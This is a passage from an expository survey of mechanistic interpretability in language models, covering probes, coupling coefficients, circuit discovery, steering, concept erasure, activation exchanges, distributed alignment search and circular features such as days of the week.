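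C(y₁, y₂) = (y₁·y₂) / ‖y₁‖²

The formula comes from splitting y₂ into C·y₁ and a remainder r at right angles to y₁. If an activation x has the reading k on y₁, then its reading on y₂ is Ck + r·x. Dunefsky and Cohan assume that x has a fixed length s and is otherwise equally likely to point in any direction that gives the reading k. The term r·x then averages to zero, and the expected reading on y₂ is Ck. The actual reading can lie anywhere in the range

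(‖y₂‖/‖y₁‖) (k cos θ ± sin θ √(s²‖y₁‖² − k²))

where θ is the angle between the functionals. For example, let y₁ = (2, 0), y₂ = (1, 1) and s = 2. The coupling coefficient is 0.5, so a reading of 2 on y₁ predicts a reading of 1 on y₂. But the activation could be (1, 1.73) or (1, −1.73), which give 2.73 and −0.73. A coupling coefficient is therefore informative only if the angle is small.

Dunefsky and Cohan tested the coefficients on about a million tokens of ordinary text from The Pile, a large training corpus. They applied both functionals to every token's vector and fitted a line to predict the object-pronoun functional's value from the subject-pronoun functional's value.

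| Head | Cosine | Coupling coefficient | Slope of fitted line | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17::14 | 0.988 | 0.712 | 0.769 | 0.957 |
| 15::13 | 0.982 | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.952 |
| 13::11 | 0.935 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.819 |

The coefficients were within 8 per cent of the slopes, even though real activations have preferred directions. If activations were equally likely to point in any direction, r² would equal the squared cosine, which is 0.977, 0.964 and 0.875 for the three heads. The measured values were slightly lower. The test also used two contrasts that should go together under almost any account of English. It shows that the coefficient approximates the slope when two functionals are nearly parallel, but provides little evidence about more distant tasks.

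### One gender feature for pronouns and occupations?

The more surprising comparison is between the pronoun contrast, "she" against "he", and the earlier occupation contrast, which sets stereotypically female jobs such as "nurse" against stereotypically male ones such as "engineer". The occupation contrast has a higher value after "My friend Mary is an excellent" than after the same words with a man's name. Path patching on one pair of prompts pointed to routes that start at the name and pass through head 6::6 and then head 9::1. At the start of the route through these two heads, the functionals for the two contrasts had a cosine similarity of 0.966. When the route began one step earlier, at the MLP in layer 1, the similarity was 0.977. Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that the model uses the same features to choose a pronoun and to guess an occupation from a name.

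Part of this similarity may arise because both functionals pass backwards through the same two heads. A head whose matrix responds far more strongly to one direction than to others turns most functionals towards that direction. For example, if a head multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, the output functionals (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their pullbacks, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine of 0.98. A useful control would carry an unrelated contrast back through heads 6::6 and 9::1. If its cosine with the pronoun functional were also near 0.97, the high value would reflect those heads rather than anything specific to gender.

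The tokens with the highest and lowest readings on the occupation functional suggest that it tracks gender. In a million tokens of The Pile, the highest readings were mostly on women's names, such as "Rita" and "Catherine", and on the endings of such names. The lowest were mostly on words such as "husband", "brother", "his" and "male". Since names were common only among the highest readings, the functional may combine gender with something about names.

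Even if the control came out badly, the functionals would still show that the model reads almost the same direction for both tasks at this point of the route. They would not show that both tasks use a single gender feature, because other routes may read other directions. Because of this overlap, as Dunefsky and Cohan point out, removing the shared direction to reduce stereotypes is likely to damage the model's use of pronouns too.

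### How the choice of functional decides what one finds

Much of the research on circuits, the subnetworks that carry out particular tasks, uses the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model should complete "After Mary and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a bottle to" with "Mary", and the usual functional is u_Mary − u_Bob. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found heads that detect the repeated name, heads that keep later heads from attending to it, and "name movers" that copy the remaining name to the output.

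Which heads contribute to a functional's value depends on the tokens it contrasts. A head that copies both names equally raises both logits by the same amount, so it contributes nothing to u_Mary − u_Bob, which concerns only which name comes next. The same head could be the largest contributor to u_Mary − u_the, because it helps make the next word a name.

A single contrast can also mix two computations, as Gao and Gao found when they replaced the invented labels with meaningful ones, such as "animal" and "food". The margin in Qwen3-4B rose to 5.4 nats, but fell to 0.35 when they swapped the two words, so that sentences about animals had the label "food". Half the sum of the two margins, 2.87, measures how strongly the model follows the examples. Half the difference, 2.52, measures how strongly it follows the meaning of the words. The circuit for invented labels accounted for only part of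 the examples' effect, and they had to add 110 heads to recover it. The effect of the words' meaning arose largely outside the circuit.

A functional for the same contrast need not come from the unembedding. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, feed the two candidate answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", to the model on their own and subtract the resulting last-layer vectors to get a direction Δr. They then run two prompts that differ in the answer, record the change Δo_c in each component's internal output, and score the component by

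S_c = Δo_c · (W_cᵀΔr) / ‖Δr‖

where W_c is the matrix through which the component writes to the stream. This is direct attribution with Δr in place of u_Paris − u_Rome. It is not obvious that it should work, because the last-layer vector at "Paris" serves to predict the word after "Paris".

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the scores identified the same heads in layers 9 to 11 as a gradient-based method. Saurez and colleagues then added directions in each head's query, key and value spaces to trace which earlier components supplied its input. They scored the resulting circuits, and those from two gradient-based methods, by how far their performance departed from the full model's across circuit sizes, where 0 is ideal. On the indirect-object task, their method scored between 0.01 and 0.06 in four models, and the better gradient method scored between 0.00 and 0.03. Their method came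 close even though it considered only the last token position and ignored normalisation. Two functionals obtained in different ways can therefore lead to similar circuits if they express the same contrast.

### Directions inside a head

Heads may themselves be too coarse a unit. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, apply singular value decomposition to the matrices of every head and MLP in GPT-2 Small. For a head's OV matrix this gives

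W_OV = Σ_k σ_k p_k q_kᵀ

Each term reads the functional q_k from the source token and writes the result along the vector p_k, with strength σ_k. The head's contribution to an output functional w is then the attention weight times

Σ_k σ_k (w·p_k)(q_k·x)

again before division by ρ. The factor w·p_k makes the choice of functional explicit, because a term counts only if it writes along a direction that w measures. One head can thus serve several tasks through different terms, and two tasks that share a head need not share a feature.

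Ahmad and colleagues trained a mask that keeps as few terms as possible while preserving the model's predictions. On the indirect-object task, about 9 per cent of the terms reproduced the model's top prediction on 77 per cent of prompts. On a pronoun task, about 3 per cent of the terms reproduced it on 86 per cent. On a task whose answer must be larger than a number in the prompt, about 5 per cent of the terms reproduced it on only 33 per cent.

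In head 6 of layer 9, one of the name movers, the seventh direction had high readings on names (3.5 on average) and negative readings on action words such as "went" and "gave" (−4.4). The twenty-eighth direction also responded to names, often more strongly at the first mention. The first direction responded almost only to the first token of the text. For the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues found separate output directions for "he" and "she", and changing the strength along these directions was enough to flip the model's prediction.

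The decomposition depends only on the model's weights, so quirks of a dataset don't affect it, but its directions may not match the functions a head performs. Singular directions are always perpendicular, so if a head reads two features whose directions are not perpendicular, at least one singular direction cannot match its feature. When two strengths σ_k are equal, the directions are also not unique. The toy head that swaps two coordinates has strengths of 1 and 1, and any pair of perpendicular directions decomposes it equally well. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, without formal justification, that the directions correspond to meaningful subroutines.

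### Does a functional pick out one circuit?

For a given prompt and functional, every component has exactly one direct contribution. Circuit discovery, however, searches for a small set of connections that can do the task without the others, and there may be many such sets. If five connections contribute 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a functional, the first two add up to 1.0 and so do the other three, so a test based only on the total cannot distinguish between the two sets.

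Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such alternatives in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that performs the indirect-object task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of their union. This overlap is very small, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46, so it is roughly twice what chance predicts, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On eight further benchmarks, the overlap was between 5 and 11 per cent.

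A theoretical argument generalises the five-connection example. If the functional is approximately a sum of contributions from connections, the number of possible subsets of connections grows so fast with model size that many subsets must have nearly the same total. Small differences between these totals do not change the prediction as long as the model scores the right answer above the alternatives by some margin.

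Twenty circuits that Chen and colleagues found with the penalty shared only 11 connections, but those 11 alone achieved over 90 per cent accuracy. They reduced the 11 to three, which reached 86.7 per cent: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. None of the three feeds the head's queries or keys, so the head cannot distinguish between positions and must average over the whole prompt. The repeated name then counts twice. If the head lowers the logits of the names it reads, as some heads in GPT-2 do, the name that appears once will end up with the higher logit. This rule gets the sign of u_Mary − u_Bob right on most prompts, but it does not use the selective attention with which Wang and colleagues explained the full model's behaviour.

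Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections are dispensable. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy above 99 per cent. Removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent, which is puzzling, because the three form a chain and removing one already breaks it. When they prohibited all three during the search, the circuits they found averaged 52.3 per cent on the full task, about as good as guessing. They found accurate circuits without the connections only when they searched separately on prompts in which the right name comes first and prompts in which it comes second. But a circuit for one of these sets could succeed by always choosing the name in the same position, regardless of which name is repeated. The separate searches are therefore weak evidence that the original task can be performed without the three connections.

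More alternative circuits are also possible when a circuit has to reproduce less of the model's output. A single contrast between two names, for example, constrains the circuit much less than a full distribution does. Chen and colleagues repeatedly searched for circuits with a method called Edge Pruning and compared the results. The least similar pair shared 34 per cent of their combined connections when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but 6.4 per cent when only the answer to the task counted. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid realisation among many and that behaviour arises from competing, partly redundant mechanisms.

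Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also found varied circuits, but conclude in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that these circuits implement the same mechanism for rare and common words. In their main task, the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the beginning of the sequence again, and has to copy the next word. They varied only how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections, but the connections specific to one frequency range also helped with words from the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations from one range could also replace those from another.

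Makou and colleagues therefore think that the search picks more or less arbitrarily among equivalent sets of connections. As a check, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and their tests did detect the difference. They also found that many evaluations are too lenient to reveal it. Keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, instead of only the selected ones, can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

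The two papers agree that a functional does not determine a unique set of connections, but they differ on whether different sets amount to different mechanisms. The small overlaps that Chen and colleagues found cannot settle this question, because Makou and colleagues show that circuits can share few connections and still compute the same thing. The copying task does not settle it for indirect objects either. Makou and colleagues did not test for differences between token positions or within components, and they cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the same name-mover head carried different internal signals depending on how the sentence was phrased. Makou and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a circuit repeat the search, keep the connections that most runs select, and test each circuit on the conditions it was not derived from.

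## How can one test whether the model uses what the functional reads?

Tracing the components that set a functional's value does not show whether anything later in the network depends on that value. The output depends directly on an output functional at the last layer, because the functional's value is the logit difference. For a probe in a middle layer, researchers have to demonstrate the dependence, because a probe can be accurate even if it reads a coordinate that no later component uses, as in the toy example with capitals and currencies. Recorded activations cannot show whether the coordinate is used, so researchers change the activations and observe the output. How much they can conclude depends on the kind of change.

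### Adding a vector

The simplest intervention adds a vector v, such as a probe's weights or a difference in means, with some strength α:

h′ = h + αv

If adding αv changes the output as intended, v can produce the behaviour at that strength, but the model may normally produce it in some other way. A large αv can push the activation far outside its usual range, where later layers may respond in ways they don't when processing ordinary text. Anyone who reports such an effect should therefore compare v with random vectors of the same length and with vectors for other tasks, and should measure what else changes in the output, as the work on dual steering did.

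In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran such comparisons on function vectors, which are sums of average head outputs that make a model carry out a task. One vector made a Qwen model put present-tense verbs into the past tense, and the other made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. On 64 prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, they added each vector to the last token's activation at one layer and measured how much the right answer's log-probability rose relative to an alternative's. They compared this gain with the gain from replacing the last token's activation, at that layer and every later one, with its value from the same prompt with correct examples.

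The function vector produced 54 per cent of that gain in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama. But it was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the shuffled and correct prompts at that layer in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues scaled it down to match the typical difference, it produced less than 2 per cent of the gain in both models.

They also tried other directions at the full length. In Llama, these achieved between −32 and 9 per cent, so the effect was specific to the function vector. In Qwen, a random direction achieved 18 per cent, but three others achieved between 61 and 67 per cent, more than the function vector. Two of these came from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so their success is unsurprising. The third was the function vector for a different task, which suggests that much of the effect in Qwen had little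 to do with the past tense.

Transplanting the correct prompt's activation at the steering layer alone also achieved less than 2 per cent. Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the activation the model naturally reaches. The choice of layer may partly explain this result. They picked layers where steering worked well, and the two kinds of prompt barely differed there, so the task information may reach the last token mainly in later layers.

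Adding a vector can also fail when the functional reads a real property. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with 3 million parameters on a puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, it can reach 425 by computing 10 × 50 − 75. The model writes out each step and can write "BACK" to return to an earlier position. A program can check at every position whether the target is still reachable, which provides exact labels throughout. Early in a solution, linear probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end.

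Nwadike and colleagues then built directions from the probe's weights, from the difference in means between correct and incorrect solutions, and by direct optimisation, which looks for the vector v that minimises

Σ L(M(h + v), a)

Here M is the frozen model, a is a correct final answer and L is the usual loss on its tokens. None of the directions reliably improved the model's answers. In tests on attention heads with 256 puzzles per setting, the mean difference at its best corrected five answers and spoiled four, while direct optimisation at its best corrected five and spoiled three. The probe direction, added at all 22 available heads, corrected three and spoiled seven. Intervening more often changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

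With five corrections and three losses, the true effect could be anything from a small harm to a gain of about three percentage points, so the tests rule out large benefits in these settings but not small ones. The objective for direct optimisation was also limited. It rewarded a higher probability of the right answer after a solution the model had already written, so it never rewarded a better search for a solution.

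It is also unclear what adding a correctness direction should do if the model uses it. For example, the model might use a signal that it has reached a dead end to trigger "BACK", in which case adding the correctness direction there could suppress a necessary "BACK" and spoil the answer. Steering changed how often the model wrote "BACK", but with no consistent pattern. The study gives good evidence that these directions are poor tools for improving answers, but much weaker evidence that the model ignores them.

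### Removing the readable information

Removal tests whether the model needs the information. For a probe with weights w, the usual operation is

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

which sets the reading w·h′ to zero for every activation. If the model then fails at the task and still does well at others, it depended on something along w.

If removing the direction has no effect, the information may still be readable along other directions. In the earlier example with correlated noise, where the class means differ only in the first coordinate, the best probe had weights proportional to (1, −0.8) and classified 80 per cent of examples correctly. Removing its direction leaves the component of each activation along (0.8, 1). The class means still differ along that direction, so a new probe classifies 59 per cent of examples correctly.

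Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, therefore repeats the removal. One fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than guessing. Then one runs the rest of the model on the altered activations and measures how much its predictions worsen. Since this procedure can remove many directions, Elazar and colleagues compared its effect with that of removing equally many random ones. In another control, they gave the true labels back to the model in a separate form, to check whether losing that property explained the worse predictions. They found that how accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model's predictions depended on it.

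LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one step. For two classes with overall mean μ, difference in means δ and within-class covariance Σ, it computes

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ

The formula reads the activation with the discriminant w but subtracts along δ, so the functional and the displacement are different vectors. In the example, it turns (h₁, h₂) into (0.8h₂, h₂), replacing the first coordinate with the best guess from the second. The activation (0.7, 1.3) becomes (1.04, 1.3). Setting the first coordinate to zero would also remove the class difference, but the mean squared change would be 1.25 instead of 0.61. LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any linear or affine edit that removes the difference.

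After this edit, both classes have the same mean activation, so for any convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. This is because a probe's average loss on each class is at least its loss at the class's mean, and its output at the shared mean is a constant guess. The guarantee covers only linear probes and the data used to estimate the means. An MLP in a later layer might still distinguish the classes by their spread.

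Even perfect erasure can overstate or understate how much the model depends on the information. It removes whatever else differs between the class means, so erasing gender also disturbs language if the French texts in a sample are mostly about men. Erasure can understate dependence because later layers can recompute the information from other tokens. McGrath and colleagues also reported in 2023 that normally inactive components can take over when researchers disable another one. A drop in performance is therefore good evidence of dependence if erasing random and unrelated directions does much less damage. If performance doesn't drop, this shows only that the model can manage without the information at that point.

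### Exchanging a reading between two runs

An exchange replaces the reading instead of deleting it. One runs the model on two prompts, A and B, that differ in a single respect, and gives run B the reading from run A. For a direction v of length 1,

h′_B = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Suppose the reading is 3 on "Mary said that" and −2 on "John said that". The exchange adds 5v to the activation for John, which changes its reading to 3 and leaves everything at right angles to v as it was. The new reading is one that the model produced itself, which limits the size of the intervention. (The swaps with the Jacobian lens were similar, but they exchanged two readings within one run.)

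The expected result is also more specific than with addition or removal, because the output should become what it would be if only that property had changed. Exchanging readings should have no effect when the two prompts have the same value of the property, or when the readings are taken along random directions. Exchanging readings between prompts that differ in some other property tests whether v carries that property as well.

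Activation patching replaces the whole activation, so it is coarser and better suited to ruling functionals out. If replacing everything that one part of the network passes to another has no effect, then no functional on that information matters, unless several effects cancel. If the replacement does have an effect, one has to replace smaller parts of the activation to find out which is responsible.

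### Quantities that the model represents but does not pass on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used coarse exchanges to test a hypothesis that linear probes strongly supported. They trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch to report one digit of a number in a given base. For a number N, a base B and a position D, the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

that is, N divided by B^D, rounded down, and then the remainder on division by B. For example, 300 = 1 × 256 + 2 × 16 + 12, so in base 16 its digits are 1, 2 and 12, and the answer for D = 1 is 2. The numbers ran from 0 to 999 and the bases from 2 to 30. On combinations of numbers and bases that were not in the training data, the models were right 99.83 per cent of the time.

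The formula suggests an algorithm that would first compute B^D, then the quotient, then the answer. Darade and Thorat fitted a linear probe for each quantity at every token and layer. They also tried to predict the quantities from N, B and D alone by linear regression.

| Quantity | R² from N, B and D | Best R² from a probe | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 0.25 | 1.00 | at the digit for D, layer 0 |
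| N / B^D, exact or rounded down | 0.50 | 0.96 | at the digit for D, layer 2 |
| The answer | 0.33 | 0.94 | at the output, layer 9 |

The quantities appear in the right order and in plausible places, but the probes could already read much of this information from the same networks before training. Training closed 98 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect R² for B^D, but at most 33 per cent for the quotients. The probes may also have scored well partly by memorising values, which control tasks are meant to expose. The probe data contained at most ten bases, so B^D took only a few dozen values, and the random split put the same combinations of B and D in both the fitting and testing data. With 384 entries per activation, a probe could come close to learning each value separately.

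Darade and Thorat then intervened on the route from the digit for D to the two output positions, first by blocking the outputs' attention to that digit in progressively more layers. Blocking the six deepest layers, 4 to 9, left accuracy at 99.75 per cent. Blocking layers 2 to 9 lowered it to 91 per cent, and adding layer 1 lowered it to 35 per cent, close to the 32 per cent they found when they blocked every layer. The outputs therefore depend mostly on what the digit's vector contains in the earliest layers.

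The decisive experiment replaced the keys and values that the outputs read from this digit, at every layer, with those from another prompt. In the question above, N = 300, B = 16 and D = 1. If the outputs received the quotient from this digit, taking these vectors from a prompt with N = 500 should change the answer from 2 to 15. Vectors from prompts that differed only in N or only in B never changed an answer. Vectors from prompts that differed only in D changed the answer to the other prompt's answer in 99.84 per cent of cases.

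The digit for D was the last token before the output, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at D could therefore affect the answer only through the route that Darade and Thorat tested. A probe can recover the quotient from this vector with an R² of 0.96, but that copy of the quotient does not contribute to the answer. Darade and Thorat suggest that the copy arises because all positions share the same weights, so a computation that is useful at the output may also run elsewhere.

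Darade and Thorat also searched for a sparse set of attention connections that could do the task alone. One fifth of the candidate connections were enough for 93 per cent accuracy, and these carried N, B and D to the output mostly separately. These experiments refute the hypothesis about where the stages happen, but the model might still use the formula and compute the quotient at the output positions, whose internal workings they did not analyse.

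### A direction that the model does use

In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Name-mover heads copy a name to the output, and other heads keep them from attending to the repeated one, mostly by signaling whether it came first or second. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for a single direction that carries this signal.

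To build a functional from what the name movers respond to, they took the difference between the attention scores that three name movers give to the two names, and computed its gradient with respect to the residual stream at the last token, just after layer 8. This functional comes from the heads' QK circuits, which observable propagation leaves out. They then swapped the functional's reading between pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the names.

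The effect is measured as the share of the logit difference between the right and wrong names that the exchange removes. At 100 per cent the model no longer prefers either name on average, and above that it prefers the wrong one. Exchanging one direction out of 768 removed 112 per cent of the difference and flipped 45 per cent of the answers, compared with 124 and 55 per cent for exchanging the entire vector. The functional thus captures most of what the vector passes on about position. This is more convincing evidence than a successful probe because the direction comes from the components that use the signal, and the exchange has the effect expected from the known circuit.

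### Learning which direction to exchange

The gradient method requires knowing which heads to examine. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns what to exchange. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of the task. For the names, it might determine whether the repeated name came first and then output the other name. DAS looks for a subspace that plays the part of the intermediate variable. If the columns of V are k perpendicular directions of length 1, the exchange is

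h′_B = h_B + V Vᵀ(h_A − h_B)

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes the training, in which gradient descent adjusts a rotation of the activation space to maximise interchange intervention accuracy, the share of exchanges after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. The original method fixes k in advance, while a variant called Boundless DAS learns it. Gradient descent avoids testing a vast number of possible subspaces, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, but the accuracy measure assumes that different variables occupy separate activations, which may not hold in real networks.

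Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another among the 3,072 hidden activations of layer 8's MLP. Previous work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They split each direction into a part that later computation can read and a part that it cannot. The MLP has only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions among its hidden activations have no effect on its output. For the residual stream, they counted a part as readable only if it affects the queries of the three name movers. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each exchange removed, then the share of answers that it flipped.

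| Exchanged between the runs | Residual stream | MLP activations |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 141%, 75% | 47%, 4% |
| Its readable part | 128%, 63% | 14%, 0.2% |
| Its unreadable part | 14%, 0.4% | 0%, 0% |
| The whole activation | 124%, 55% | −8%, 0% |

The direction in the stream keeps nearly all of its effect without its unreadable part. It also has a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient direction, although DAS did not use the heads to find it. Exchanging only the component along this direction has a larger effect than exchanging the whole vector, so the rest of the vector must partly counteract it. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without the part that cannot influence anything, and exchanging the entire MLP activation slightly helps the right answer.

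### The dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues use a network that copies a number x to explain how a useless part of a direction can be essential to the direction's effect. The network's three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first value has no connection to the output. The second is connected but always zero, so the third alone determines the output.

Now exchange the reading along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

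1. The readings are 5/√2 and 1/√2, and they differ only because the first hidden value differs.
2. The exchange adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0), so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network behaves as if its input were 5, though the third value is still 1. The vector v reads the disconnected value when used as a functional and writes to the dormant value when used as a displacement. Using v for both turns a correlation that the network does not use into an effect that it never normally produces. In general, such a vector is an equal mixture of a direction that distinguishes the prompts without affecting the output and a direction that affects the output without distinguishing the prompts.

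Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and expect it to be common, because any MLP between two communicating components is likely to contain both ingredients. They found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. In MLPs at many layers of GPT-2 XL, they learned directions that changed the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", and these too failed without their disconnected part. They showed that such exchanges closely resemble a popular way of editing facts by changing an MLP's weights. A successful edit at some layer is therefore no evidence that the model stores the fact there.

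Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that activations vary in whatever directions the inputs produce, and see no reason why this variation should avoid directions that the next matrix maps to zero. They apply the test to the third hidden value of the toy network, which everyone accepts as the right answer. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a readable part of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Exchanging along that part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the correct direction would fail the test.

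This calculation depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which brings the output to 5, the full effect, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the result worse. But the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after rescaling, because a network with a single output number has only one readable direction. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 readable directions, and the test did separate the two learned directions there.

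Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the effect by the fraction of the logit difference removed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the wrong name has the remaining probability, about half of the logit difference disappears but the answer stays the same. In their view, flipping 4 per cent of answers means that DAS found nothing in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with this effect would flip the answer. The 0.505 example is also far from typical here, since the average logit difference is 3.5. Removing 47 per cent of that lowers the odds of the right name from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction.

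The objection to the experiment with facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on one pair of facts, so it may only insert the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. Makelov and colleagues had done this for the name task, where the test sentences used new names, places and templates.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, a single direction flipped about 70 per cent of answers in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. They also traced how the signal builds up. An exchange before layer 8 flipped 11 per cent of answers, and one in the output of that layer's attention flipped 48 per cent. No single head was enough, so several heads write the signal together.

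The MLP may take no part in the task, or it may contain two contributions that cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit that their experiments cannot exclude cancellation. The result with random weights favours their view that the MLP takes no part, because a direction that exists regardless of the weights is not evidence of what the MLP learned. Researchers who exchange activations along a learned direction should also exchange the whole activation and explain any large gap between the two results. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, which every earlier contribution at a position has to pass through.

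### Does the model compute from the edited value?

An exchange can produce the predicted answer either by changing a variable the model uses or by pushing the model towards that answer. Varying what the model has to do next can distinguish the two. Suppose a model keeps a running count of 3 and an exchange sets it to 5. The model should then answer 7 if the next instruction is to add 2, and 10 if it is to double the count. An exchange that only promotes "7" would produce "7" in both cases.

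Shih and colleagues built such a test. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves, so the model cannot get it by counting them. At the token for the current state s, the researchers changed this bit inside the model and left the written text alone:

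h′ = h + P(μ_s̃ − μ_s)

Here s̃ is the same state with the bit flipped, μ denotes the mean activation for a state, and P projects onto a 16-dimensional subspace estimated from differences in class means.

Shih and colleagues used two sets of rules for the moves. The model's next state followed from the edited bit in 80 per cent of cases with one set and 91 per cent with the other. Editing equally large subspaces that were random or orthogonal to the estimated one gave about 2 per cent. When they kept the edit and changed the upcoming move, the prediction changed to match. They also inserted an activation from a real text in which the next state conflicted with the current move. Under the first set of rules, the model followed the current move in 80 per cent of cases and the inserted text's continuation in 20 per cent. A Mistral model gave similar results.

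They then built a function vector for the same task. It produced the target state in 64 per cent of cases, not far below the 80 per cent for the edit. But its cosine with the edit was only 0.25, and at most 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. That is well above the 0.4 per cent expected of a random vector, so the function vector lies partly in the subspace, but it acts mostly through other directions. Someone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that both interventions changed the same variable.

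This test requires a known rule for how the variable should affect later steps, which most natural-language tasks lack. Shih and colleagues also knew where to look, because they had trained the model to write its state at a known token. The name-position direction in GPT-2 comes closest among cases without such training, because an independently described group of heads uses it to decide which name to copy.

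## When does a single functional give a wrong or incomplete account?

The name-position signal in GPT-2 has only two values, first and second, so one direction is enough to represent it. Some variables need more than one direction. Even when one is enough, a functional may fail on new data, other functionals may fit the old data equally well, and the model may combine the functional's value with others in ways that no weighted sum can express.

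### Variables that need more than one dimension

Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. If α runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the model places each day near the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

in a plane within the activation space. The table shows the readings of three functionals on these points.

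| Weights | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |
| (0.97, 0.22) | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.00 | −0.78 | −0.97 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

The first functional gives the same reading for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. Adding the second functional separates all three pairs. The third functional, which is slightly tilted, gives every day a different reading, but Monday and Tuesday are only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 in the plane, so a little noise is enough to mix them up. It also places Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving two days ahead lowers its reading by 0.97 from Monday but raises it by 1.40 from Friday, although both moves are the same rotation in the plane.

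One functional can still detect one day, since only Monday has a value above 0.8 on the first functional. Engels and colleagues accept that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, but they object to the assumption that every feature is one-dimensional. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible, because they can be studied separately, but the two coordinates of a circle depend on each other.

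To test whether models use the circle, researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted two functionals to read the cosine and sine of the day's angle on the circle, replaced these readings with those of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the plane holds enough information for the task. But GPT-2 also has a circle and answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so having one does not guarantee that a model can do the arithmetic.

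We also can't infer the model's algorithm from the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding six and eight to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating half a turn around the circle. The features it uses for the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal addition, and not 12.

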